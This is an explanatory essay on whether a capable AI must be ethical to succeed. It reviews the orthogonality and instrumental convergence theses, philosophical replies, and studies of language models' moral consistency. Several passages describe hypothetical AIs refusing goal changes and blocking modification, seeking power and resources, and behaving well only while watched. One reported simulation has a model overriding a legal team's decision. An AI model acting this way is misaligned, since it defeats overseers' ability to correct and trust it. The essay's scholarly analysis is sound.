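# Must an advanced AI be more ethical than humans to succeed?

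## What is being claimed, and the terms of the argument

Some writers hold that a highly capable AI would have to be ethical, perhaps more ethical than people are, to succeed. They think an AI that lied, stole or mistreated others would eventually fail at its own projects.

The claim comes from a wider debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. The debate is over whether designers must build good conduct into such a system or can expect it to develop with intelligence. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that it would develop in the long run, and the AI researcher Mark Waser began a related line of argument in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008). Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman gave an early opposing reply in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*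 (2010).

There are two largely separate arguments for the claim. The competence argument is that very high general ability includes ethical reasoning, which would guide the agent's conduct. The selection argument is that unethical agents do badly among capable ethical ones, who detect them and then shun or punish them. The competence argument would still apply to a superintelligence alone on an empty planet, but the selection argument would not, because there would be no other agents to cheat or to detect the cheating. Conversely, selection can act on trading programs that have no notion of right and wrong. If programs lose their partners whenever they renege on a deal, selection can eliminate the ones that renege.

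Hall uses both. He expects most societies of AIs with poor ethics to exhaust themselves fighting and die off, and he expects any AI as clever as a human to follow this reasoning and see the value of a conscience. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Peter Voss, an early critic, complained of "vague and shifting definitions". The complaint also applies to much of the later debate, so the terms need some care.

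### Goals and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. If someone saves money to visit a sister, saving is an instrumental goal and the visit, or perhaps the sister's company, is the final goal. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which many people aim to do but hardly anyone wants for itself. They file to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

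Instrumental rationality is skill in choosing means to whatever ends one has. Bostrom uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense when he defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish this instrumental intelligence from general intelligence. Some of the apparent disagreement over whether intelligent machines would be moral comes from these two uses of the word. The competence argument is about general ability. It would be unlikely to succeed if it were about instrumental rationality alone, since skill at finding means doesn't help an agent judge which ends are worth pursuing.

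Treating others well can be a goal of either kind. *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki entry by JoshuaFox, lists the ordinary instrumental reasons for cooperating: people expect a benefit in return, want a reputation that will bring cooperation later, want to signal that they are truly altruistic, or live in a society that rewards cooperation and punishes misbehaviour. In this report, instrumental cooperation means that an agent cooperates only because doing so serves its other goals, and only while it does. Bostrom imagines an AI whose one final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It may treat people well for as long as this brings more decimals. If destroying humanity would bring more, the AI would change its conduct at once, without any change in its goal.

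### "Ethical", "succeed" and "more ethical than humans"

An agent can know what is right, act rightly, or care about what is right, and none of these guarantees the others. A swindler who exploits his victims' sense of obligation may understand it very well. A machine can act acceptably without knowing or caring what is right. Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* cites aircraft, which are built for safety with devices that alert the pilot when the ground is near or another plane is on a collision path. The same article describes a faulty program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. Its effects were good before 2000 and bad afterwards, though the program had not changed. Good conduct under observed conditions is therefore weak evidence about conduct under other conditions.

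Here, caring about what is right means having it among one's final goals. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes this from knowing what is right. It says that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, but that its designers would still have to specify its original motivations. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise predicts that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, whatever its capacity for moral judgement.

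Even sympathetic writers define ethics differently. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition, on which morality's function is "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Conduct that has this effect seems to be enough. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel sets a stricter test in *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), a friendly commentary on Waser. He counts a code of behaviour as ethics only if the agent could adopt it or not, believes that following it benefits others, and reasons that it would have acted differently without it. An agent that cooperates only as a means to its own goals fails this test, because it would have acted the same way without the code.

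"Succeed" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean surviving, gaining power, or achieving one's own goals. People often don't distinguish these in ordinary speech because most human goals are easier to achieve with life and influence. Bostrom treats survival and resources as things that agents with very different final goals have instrumental reasons to want, which implies that having them is different from achieving the goal. A courier who delivers the message and dies on the way home has achieved her goal but has not survived. The difference is greater for software, because a program that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, provided that something keeps pursuing the goal.

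Hall's measure of success is different because it applies to groups. He argues that moral codes have tended to make the societies that obey them more numerous, enviable and militarily powerful, and better at spreading their ideas. That could be true even if the individuals who do best inside such a society are the ones who cheat on its code. One could also make the whole claim true by definition, by counting only the achievement of worthwhile goals as success. Unethical success would then be impossible, but the definition would give no information about what an unethical AI could do.

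Being more ethical than humans might mean stricter conduct, wider concern or better judgement. Stricter conduct means keeping more faithfully to standards that people already profess, with fewer lies and broken promises. Hall partly means this when he imagines, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a future in which humans are the least honest and most self-deceiving of all thinking creatures. Wider concern means giving weight to more beings. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle, in which people extended compassion from themselves, their families and their tribes to other nations and races. Better judgement means getting hard cases right where people get them wrong. In his essay of 2000, Hall looks forward to machines with a moral sense keen enough to see past the law, which he considers a "political garbage dump",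 and tell right from wrong.

The two arguments support different items on this list. The competence argument would most naturally support better judgement. The selection argument bears mostly on conduct, because others can catch and punish it, and gives little reason to expect an agent's concern to extend to creatures that cannot retaliate. Punishment also doesn't push anyone beyond the standard that the punishers enforce, so the selection argument supports "more ethical than humans", rather than just "ethical", only if the AI's partners are stricter than people are or better at catching offences.

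### The prisoner's dilemma

Hall observes that many dealings among social animals resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which the best choice for each individual conflicts with what is best for the group. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting means benefiting from others' cooperation without contributing one's share. A common set of payoffs follows, with the points going to the player whose choice is on the left.

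| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 (reward) | 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **Defect** | 5 (temptation) | 1 (punishment) |

A player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3 by cooperating. The ordering 5 > 3 > 1 > 0 makes the game a dilemma. When the players meet repeatedly, it also matters that a pair earns 6 points per round by cooperating and only 5 when one exploits the other. Taking turns at exploitation therefore averages 2.5 points each per round, less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

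The defector therefore does better in a single encounter, and anyone who thinks that defectors lose overall has to appeal to something outside the table, such as a fine. If each defection carries a fine of more than 2 points, defecting earns less than 3 against a cooperator and less than 0 against a defector. A self-interested player who would have defected will now cooperate, without any improvement in character.

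### The competence argument, step by step

1. Success requires understanding ethics.
2. Whoever understands ethics applies it to its own goals.
3. So a successful AI acts ethically.

The argument moves from understanding ethics to caring about it to acting on it, and much depends on what "understanding" means. An AI that works among people needs to predict what they will resent, forgive or regard as a betrayal. Success in most human settings plausibly requires that much understanding, but a swindler has it too, and it hasn't led him to question his goals. If understanding ethics instead means grasping why cruelty is wrong, in a way that would give any agent pause about its own aims, it is easier to believe that the agent would revise its goals, but harder to see why it would need that understanding to succeed. A defender has to find one meaning of "understanding" on which it is both necessary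 for success and leads an agent to revise its goals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* lists the step from moral knowledge to moral decisions among the assumptions behind the hope that smarter AIs will be more moral, since an AI might know about morality and still decide on other grounds.

Waser argues from foresight rather than moral insight, claiming that any intelligence with adequate foresight will realise that unconcern for others works only for a short while before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". This is the selection argument from the point of view of the agent being selected. It depends on there being others who notice the agent's unconcern and can do it some damage. It therefore supports only good conduct under threat, which an agent with no interest in ethics would also show if it cooperated for instrumental reasons.

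### The selection argument, premise by premise

1. Capable ethical agents are numerous enough or strong enough to make a difference.
2. They can tell who is unethical.
3. They can shun or punish unethical agents, and they will.
4. The unethical agent needs what they withhold.

If all four premises hold, the unethical agent does worse than it would have by behaving ethically. Whether the last premise holds depends on the agent's outside option, which is what it can get if others refuse to deal with it.

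A toy calculation with the payoffs above shows how detection and the outside option interact. Suppose every potential partner is a cooperator who refuses to play with anyone it recognises as a cheat. An honest agent earns 3. A cheat earns 5 if partners don't recognise it and its outside option, *o*, if they do. If partners recognise cheats with probability *d*, cheating earns 5(1 − *d*) + *od* on average. For outside options below 3, this is more than honesty earns whenever *d* is less than 2/(5 − *o*). With an outside option of 0, cheating earns more than honesty unless partners recognise at least 40 per cent of cheats. With an outside option of 2, they have to recognise at least two-thirds. Once the outside option reaches 3, cheating never does worse than honesty, however good the detection. The model leaves out repeated meetings and punishment. Punishment can hurt even an agent that needs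 nothing from anybody, but only if someone has the power to reach it.

The conclusion also assumes that many capable agents are already ethical. In a population of cheats, recognising a cheat helps nobody, and an honest newcomer who cooperates earns 0 from each encounter while its partner earns 5. Goertzel calls ethics an attractor, meaning that a society with the right characteristics that almost has ethics will eventually evolve it. He adds that there could be other attractors with very different properties, and he doubts that ethics is an attractor at all where some members are vastly more capable than the rest. So the argument may explain why honesty persists among agents of roughly equal capability without explaining how it began.

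Hall, Waser, Cannon and Fox do not treat the argument as a reason to leave an AI's ethics to chance. Hall thinks AIs would eventually evolve consciences by themselves, but only after many of their civilisations had risen and fallen, so he wants humans to give them consciences to begin with. Waser believes that sociability will always become the stronger drive eventually, but grants that a badly designed AI could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. The blogger Lincoln Cannon, in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), doubts that it could, but agrees with Fox that nobody should rely on benevolence to emerge unaided.

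### From ethical AI to safe humans

Even if one of the arguments works, it protects people only if competence or selection favours an ethics that protects humans. Selection could produce AIs that scrupulously keep their word to one another but recognise no duties to outsiders, much as honest traders may eat meat with a clear conscience. Competence might not lead to such an ethics either. The philosopher David Pearce argues in *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019) that a godlike ability to take every perspective does not entail friendliness to humans in particular. He finds it unclear how a benevolent superintelligence could want "omnivorous killer apes" to go on walking the Earth in their current form.

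The advocates do not promise humans special treatment either. Waser rejects the view that human needs should always take priority over those of machines, and wants a morality that does not distinguish between minds by what they run on. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall hopes that machines will become friends and teachers to the people who earn their company. He also says that AIs more honest and less selfish than humans might refuse to deal with us, and that we would deserve it.

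## The orthogonality thesis: intelligence and goals as separate things

Writers who doubt that intelligence brings good conduct usually start from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. In his examples, a superintelligence's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, or to maximise the number of paperclips.

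He allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid probably wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

### How much the definition settles

Much of the thesis follows from Bostrom's definition of intelligence as, roughly, instrumental rationality, which is skill at achieving goals, whatever they are. For example, a program that finds the fastest route to a hospital will also find a bank robber the fastest route away from the bank.

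Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains as most people do, except those that fall on a future Tuesday. He would always choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on another day. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that judgment, because the man might still be excellent at planning and, for example, book his surgery for a Tuesday to save the cost of the anaesthetic.

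Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if objective moral facts exist and anyone who fully understood them would want to obey them, an agent might plan superbly without the faculty needed to understand them. Here the thesis is no longer true by definition, because planning at the highest level may turn out to require that faculty. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini report that Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence but reject it for the richer, self-examining kind that they think a dangerous AI would need.

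The definition also caused trouble in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), which discusses whether a goal can be stupid. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, an AI safety non-profit, at the time. Goertzel defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, which leaves the choice of goal open, but he still felt that reshaping every molecule in the universe into Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by Goertzel's own goals, and that "stupid" in this sense was not the opposite of "intelligent" as either of them had defined it. He was right about the definitions, but people ordinarily call someone foolish for what he wants as well as for how he pursues it, and Goertzel wanted a notion of intelligence that allowed for this.

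### The debt to Hume

According to Bostrom, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. People also need a desire, which Hume called a passion. For example, people who believe the kitchen is on fire leave the house because they don't want to burn. If Hume was right, an AI could hold every true belief about ethics and have no desire to act on them. This would answer the objection that enough intelligence would produce moral beliefs, which would then produce moral motives.

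Hume's view is controversial, and Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold without it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire might outweigh them, as when people keep smoking although they believe they ought to quit. A highly intelligent agent might also never form the motivating beliefs, or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires. The first reply seems the most useful, since a superintelligence that worked among people would probably form many beliefs about ethics. A defender of the competence argument would have the difficult task of showing that moral beliefs become irresistible as understanding grows.

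### Armstrong's case that such agents are possible

*General Purpose Intelligence*, by Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest defence of the thesis. Armstrong compares the thesis to Hume's but sets the theory of morality aside and asks which programs could exist. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't remain efficient, and no agent could function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to write down. So he defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goal that is simple enough to be feasible and doesn't refer to their own intelligence.

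Armstrong begins with AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a program that maximises a reward signal with unlimited computing power. In theory, no other reward-maximiser outperforms it by more than a constant, and it works for any reward, so it could be paired with any measurable goal. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong next imagines a similar being whose task is to design an agent that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the being could succeed, such an agent is possible, even though the being itself isn't. Anyone who denies this has to name a goal that no efficient program could pursue, and hold that a human society with a million years and huge resources would fail to build such a program. The argument is persuasive if intelligence means efficiency at collecting reward, but it won't convince anyone who rejects that definition.

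Some designs for a human-level AI have a separate utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes that the program tries to maximise. Human builders could change such an AI's goal simply by replacing that function. For designs without one, Armstrong thinks builders who could make a human-level AI could also give it any goal that at least one person has ever had. Those goals vary widely, since people have included saints, serial killers and self-cannibals.

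Armstrong extends the range of possible goals with a thought experiment. Someone with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything the gunman wants, and the threat makes them no less intelligent. Armstrong proposes putting both parties into one program. A simple part checks whether the work advances some goal and threatens to erase the clever part if it doesn't, so the clever part does the work to survive. The clever part doesn't want the goal for its own sake, which makes this odd evidence about final goals. But it may be enough to predict what the whole program will do, and Armstrong expects a human-like captive to adopt the gunman's goals before long.

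Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superintelligence, because the process that produced one might not be able to reach every goal. He says the thesis could fail in two ways. Large categories of goals might be out of reach, or all superintelligences that humans design might end up with one of a small set of goals. The competence argument needs something like the second, which he finds much less plausible. Designers with immoral goals would try to stop their AI from becoming moral, and a self-improving AI that wanted to keep its goals would resist the change too, so all these efforts would have to fail for the goals to converge.

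Armstrong's other argument uses an oracle, meaning a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose someone connects an oracle to an ordinary human-level AI with a bad goal. The AI asks what each action would lead to and picks the one that best serves its goal. Together they make up a superintelligent agent with a bad goal, so anyone who thinks such agents are impossible must think oracles are impossible too. A defender of convergence could accept this and say that a mind with enough understanding would refuse to answer a poisoner's questions. But then the ability to predict consequences, which every superintelligence needs, would be unavailable to anyone with the wrong purpose, and Armstrong finds that hard to believe. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, not to have proved it.

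### Possible agents and likely ones

Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. In his conclusion, he says an AI that values only the decimals of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) debated this step in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*. Goertzel objected that Bostrom gives no evidence for the comparison, and asked "who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He instead proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that levels of intelligence and kinds of goal are highly correlated in practice. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) pointed out that thermodynamics allows your head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao, but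 nobody worries about it. He also argued that the AIs people build won't be random draws from all possible minds, because people will design and teach them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a related objection from biology. In living things, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival and flourishing, so the paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden and that the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic. This may be a good reason to doubt that intelligence ever develops without values. But a leopard's intelligence is also value-laden, so the argument gives little reason to expect those values to be ethical.

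The strict competence argument says an AI must be ethical to succeed, so it is false if a capable, successful and unethical AI could exist. That possibility is compatible with the milder claim that clever AIs will usually turn out ethical, and Goertzel's complaint is relevant to this milder version. Anyone who predicts disaster also needs a claim about likelihood, which the orthogonality thesis doesn't supply. Bales and colleagues advise both sides to look at the goals that future systems are likely to have, given their makers' intentions and training methods.

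Still, Goertzel's complaint supports the competence argument less than it might seem to. If an AI's goals depend on how people build and teach it, then good goals come from good teaching, and a badly taught AI might be just as clever. Goertzel himself hoped that OpenCog, the system he was developing, would turn out benevolent if "raised properly".

### Why an agent would usually keep its goals

Goertzel also predicted that a superintelligence built to calculate pi would probably lose that goal and end up with a less idiotic one. Muehlhauser couldn't see why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and then change it. His puzzlement rests on an argument about goal preservation, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity". Suppose someone offers to make the pi-calculating AI care about poetry instead.

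1. The AI predicts what would follow from accepting. Its future self would put its computing power into poetry.
2. It judges this future by its present goal. There would be fewer decimals of pi, which is bad.
3. It judges refusal by the same goal. There would be more decimals, which is good.
4. So it refuses, and has a reason to stop anyone from making the change without its consent.

The future self might be delighted with poetry, but the agent judges the change by its present goal, which gives that delight no value. The argument applies equally to good and bad goals, so an AI that cared about people would refuse to become indifferent to them. It applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent revises its instrumental goals as it learns more. It also assumes that the agent's present final goals are the only standard it has. A defender of the competence argument will dispute this assumption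 in the second step, saying that a sufficiently thoughtful agent would also ask whether its goal was worth having.

Bostrom accepts that agents will sometimes change their final goals on purpose. An agent might already want to become an agent moved by compassion. It might drop part of its goal because storing that part takes more resources than its rare use justifies. It might also change its goals to please or frustrate other agents who care what it wants. Humans let their goals drift too. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it.

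His most interesting exception concerns agents whose goals others can inspect. Suppose a trading program's only goal is profit. A supplier considers shipping it goods before payment, but reads its goals, sees that it would keep the goods without paying if it could get away with it, and declines. The program could rewrite itself to value keeping promises for their own sake, and let the supplier check the result. This would serve its old goal, because a trusted program makes more profit. After the change, it would keep a promise even when breaking it would be more profitable. Self-interest would then have produced an agent that cares about at least one part of ethics, provided that the inspection is reliable and that faking the change isn't easier.

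Goertzel doubts that AIs would keep preserving their goals under competition. An AI willing to create any kind of successor has more designs to choose from than one that creates only successors sharing its goals, so the first will probably produce the winner. He may be right that agents which guard their goals would lose such a contest. But the first AI has no reason to welcome the victory of a successor with different goals, unless it aimed to produce powerful successors from the start. The contest would also reward power, which is compatible with many kinds of goal.

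### Whether cooperation is a convergent goal

The orthogonality thesis is about final goals, so it leaves open whether ethical conduct is the best way to achieve them. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing what is useful to it. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

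Goertzel asks whether a "wide range" means 90 per cent of agents or 0.01 per cent. The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more exact in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He imagines an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, and defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, with whatever probabilities. He proves that if one option lets the agent do everything a second option would and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival is usually such an option, because a surviving agent can generally do nothing and get the outcome its death would have led to.

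In most real choices, though, each option closes off something. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any single outcome to a probability of one-half, leaving the others at one-sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will prefer the first position. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, where its chance is one-half instead of one-third. If we don't know an agent's goals, we can't predict its choice by asking which position gives it more power. Tarsney concludes that agents are most predictably drawn to power when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The attraction of power may tell us relatively little about agents in a world of many powers, where seeking more is risky and requires sacrifices.

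Bostrom doesn't include cooperation among his categories, but Armstrong does, saying that any agent would generally benefit from being able to cooperate with others of similar ability, and from being skilled at negotiating, threatening and cajoling. Tarsney doesn't discuss cooperation as a convergent goal, but his test suggests when it would be one. Partners let an agent do more, but its promises to them rule out some of what it could otherwise do. A mining robot that shares its neighbours' railway can sell ore it could never have moved alone, but it can no longer dig under their land if it has promised not to. Cooperation would clearly pass the test if the robot could keep its promises and still do everything it could have done alone. That will seldom be exactly true, but it comes closest when the outside option is poor, because the robot then gives up little by making promises.

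An AI's incentives therefore depend greatly on whether it has rivals. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would have reason to acquire resources without limit, whereas one that arrived after others had secured everything within reach might have no room to expand. He admits that nobody fully understands how strategic considerations among powerful agents complicate this. Armstrong's phrase "of similar ability" also implies that rivals matter, since an agent gains less from cooperating with partners as it outgrows them. He notes that an AI would stop cooperating, or stop accumulating power and resources, once doing so no longer served its purpose. But it would have less occasion to stop accumulating resources, because they remain useful when there is nobody left to cooperate with.

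## Whether a competent mind must reason ethically, and whether that would guide it

According to the competence argument, an agent must understand ethics to succeed, and an agent that understands ethics applies it to its own goals. A swindler is a good test of both steps because he understands his victims' morals and exploits them.

### How much ethics success requires

A scammer who phones elderly people and pretends to be a grandson in trouble has to know that grandparents feel obliged to help, that a plea for secrecy is more convincing from someone who sounds ashamed, and that people who have already sent money hate to think they were fooled. If he didn't understand these norms, he would earn less. Negotiators and nurses need much of the same knowledge, and so would an AI that did their work. An AI that succeeded by designing better batteries might need much less of it.

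But the caller can treat "lying is wrong" as a fact about what makes people angry, much as an anthropologist can describe the rules of a blood feud without joining in. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines moral competence as the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and make judgements that suit the context. It defines moral agency separately, as the capacity to act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for one's conduct. The caller has much of this competence. He notices his victim's age, her trust and her fear for her family, as a decent person would, and he uses them to decide what to say next.

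### What present language models have shown

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to predict text and then usually receive further training in how to respond. Some researchers distinguish these models' moral performance, which is morally acceptable output, from a stricter notion of moral competence, which is the ability to produce that output for morally appropriate reasons. The caller lacks moral competence in this strict sense, even though his moral performance is excellent until he receives the money.

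Models often perform well at moral reasoning. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), leading models wrote rubrics, or marking guides, for moral analyses of particular cases, and these captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in rubrics written by people. There is also some evidence from inside the models. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers used a simple linear method to identify broad moral categories in a model's internal activity. It also describes "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. Unlike a manipulator, who does this on purpose, a model may do it only because it learned from text in which people write for their audience.

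*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares models' moral justifications with their choices. It grades the justifications on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale, whose top stages appeal to social contracts and universal principles. All 13 models tested gave mostly top-stage justifications, a pattern very different from that of people. Some models gave these justifications for choices that matched lower stages. This mismatch matters more to the competence argument than the high grades do, because the argument depends on moral reasoning affecting conduct.

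Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested conduct more directly, though in simulation. They put nine models in charge of three decisions:

- An agent monitoring an industrial site detects a leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one because of the cost.
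- An agent at a financial firm can answer a customer's question about data policy or, as its employer prefers, just send a link.

The researchers tested whether the models' choices were consistent, not which options they chose, because either choice is defensible in each case. Each scenario came in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, and at five levels of stakes. Some versions added that everyone affected and everyone in authority favoured the same option. A coherent agent would ignore the wording, change its behaviour in only one direction as the stakes rose, avoid deciding at random, and take the option that everyone favoured.

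After 10,500 trials per model, no model managed this in all three scenarios. Rewording alone could change how often a model took an action by more than 50 percentage points for eight of the nine models, and by as much as 99 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 out of 1 for the leak and 0.21 for the data question. Some failures came from too much firmness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put so much weight on openness that it still gave the customer details of the data policy after the legal team had said the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

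Three scripted scenarios are a small sample, and later models may do better. Still, people already use models like these for a lot of real work, so a fair amount of practical success evidently doesn't require steady moral judgement. More ambitious projects may require it. But the test measures only behaviour, so a patient manipulator could pass it by behaving well until a large enough account came along. Libert and colleagues present coherence as necessary for good conduct, but don't claim that it is sufficient.

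Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, sets stricter conditions, saying that an AI would have ethics of its own only if it could work out which moral principles to follow, intended to act on them, and could revise them when it found inconsistencies. Otherwise it merely conforms to other people's ethics. He thinks current language models fall short, partly because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word. That reason fits awkwardly with his view that what counts is what a system can do, not how it does it. His conditions do help to show what is missing in the manipulator, who may be able to work out moral principles and spot their inconsistencies but doesn't intend to follow them. The competence argument works only if enough skill at moral reasoning would produce that intention.

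### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, try to show something close to this. They criticize the usual argument that AI threatens human survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true of a different kind of intelligence. An AI would escape human control because of its general intelligence, which resembles ours but is greater, while the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow.

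Müller and Cannon argue that an AI would have to think beyond its assigned task to become dangerous. An ordinary chess program considers only chess moves. To threaten anyone, it would have to realise that its results also depend on the electricity supply, its opponents' state of mind and its own survival. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would have to think like the general, and they see no reason why it wouldn't also reason about its own goals.

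Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. In the usual story, it can work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it apparently can't come to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first two thoughts but not the third. Someone raised to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life, and they would expect a superintelligence to be at least as capable of this.

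This works better against the Go machine than against the telephone swindler, who already knows that some things matter more than money, because his income depends on his victims believing it. Müller and Cannon reply to such cases that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. That is true, but it shows only that a generally intelligent agent can do so, and the competence argument requires that it would.

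The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since otherwise it would lack an ability humans have. He doesn't know how often it would. But it would judge any new goal by its present one and so, as the last section explained, would usually keep the one it had. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. Suppose a machine wants only paperclips, and a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The machine would agree, because agreeing produces more paperclips.

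He also addresses the thoughts that seemed closed to AlphaGo+++, by distinguishing between considering a claim and concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would stop it from believing so. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "utility" means games of Go won. The claim could be restated without reference to the machine's goal, as saying that killing all humans would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could accept that and still have no reason to care.

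An AI can therefore know what people value without valuing it, just as a swindler can know that his victim will be devastated and swindle him anyway. So designers who give an AI a badly worded goal can't count on it to correct the mistake once it is clever enough to understand what they meant. It will probably understand, but it will act on that understanding only if its goal already refers to their intentions. The designers must have included that reference earlier, when the system was much less clever and they understood the problem less well.

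Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal by which it judges everything. He suggests that people change their goals more readily because they are confused about what they want. A single-minded machine would be more like a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. That may describe an AI with a precisely stated goal. An AI that training left as confused as a person might well revise its goals, but the revisions could lead it away from ethics as easily as towards it.

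### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

Häggström accepts that his argument would fail if three philosophical claims were all true. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths, so that robbing a widow is wrong whatever anyone thinks. A suitable form of cognitivism holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover these truths. Moral internalism holds that moral judgement necessarily motivates, so an agent that sincerely judged the robbery wrong would have some motive not to commit it. For the three claims to defeat his argument, that motive must also be strong enough to determine what the agent does. Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true, but he won't give it a probability of zero.

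At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström considers possibilities between this and full orthogonality, in which an AI's goals change over time and end up at one of a limited number of stopping points. The orthogonality thesis suggests that nearly any goal could be a stopping point, and the Tall Order that there is only one. If there were a few dozen, designers would have less freedom than Bostrom supposes, but the AI's initial goals would still matter a great deal.

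Dung examines the argument from realism and internalism in more detail. In a 2020 survey, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism, the view that someone can make a sincere moral judgement and be unmoved by it. These figures don't show how many hold both realism and internalism, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

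Many internalists hold a weaker view than the competence argument needs. They say moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives may outweigh moral ones. A machine might not be normal or rational in the relevant sense. Dung sets this possibility aside and grants the strongest version of internalism, that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has a motive to do it.

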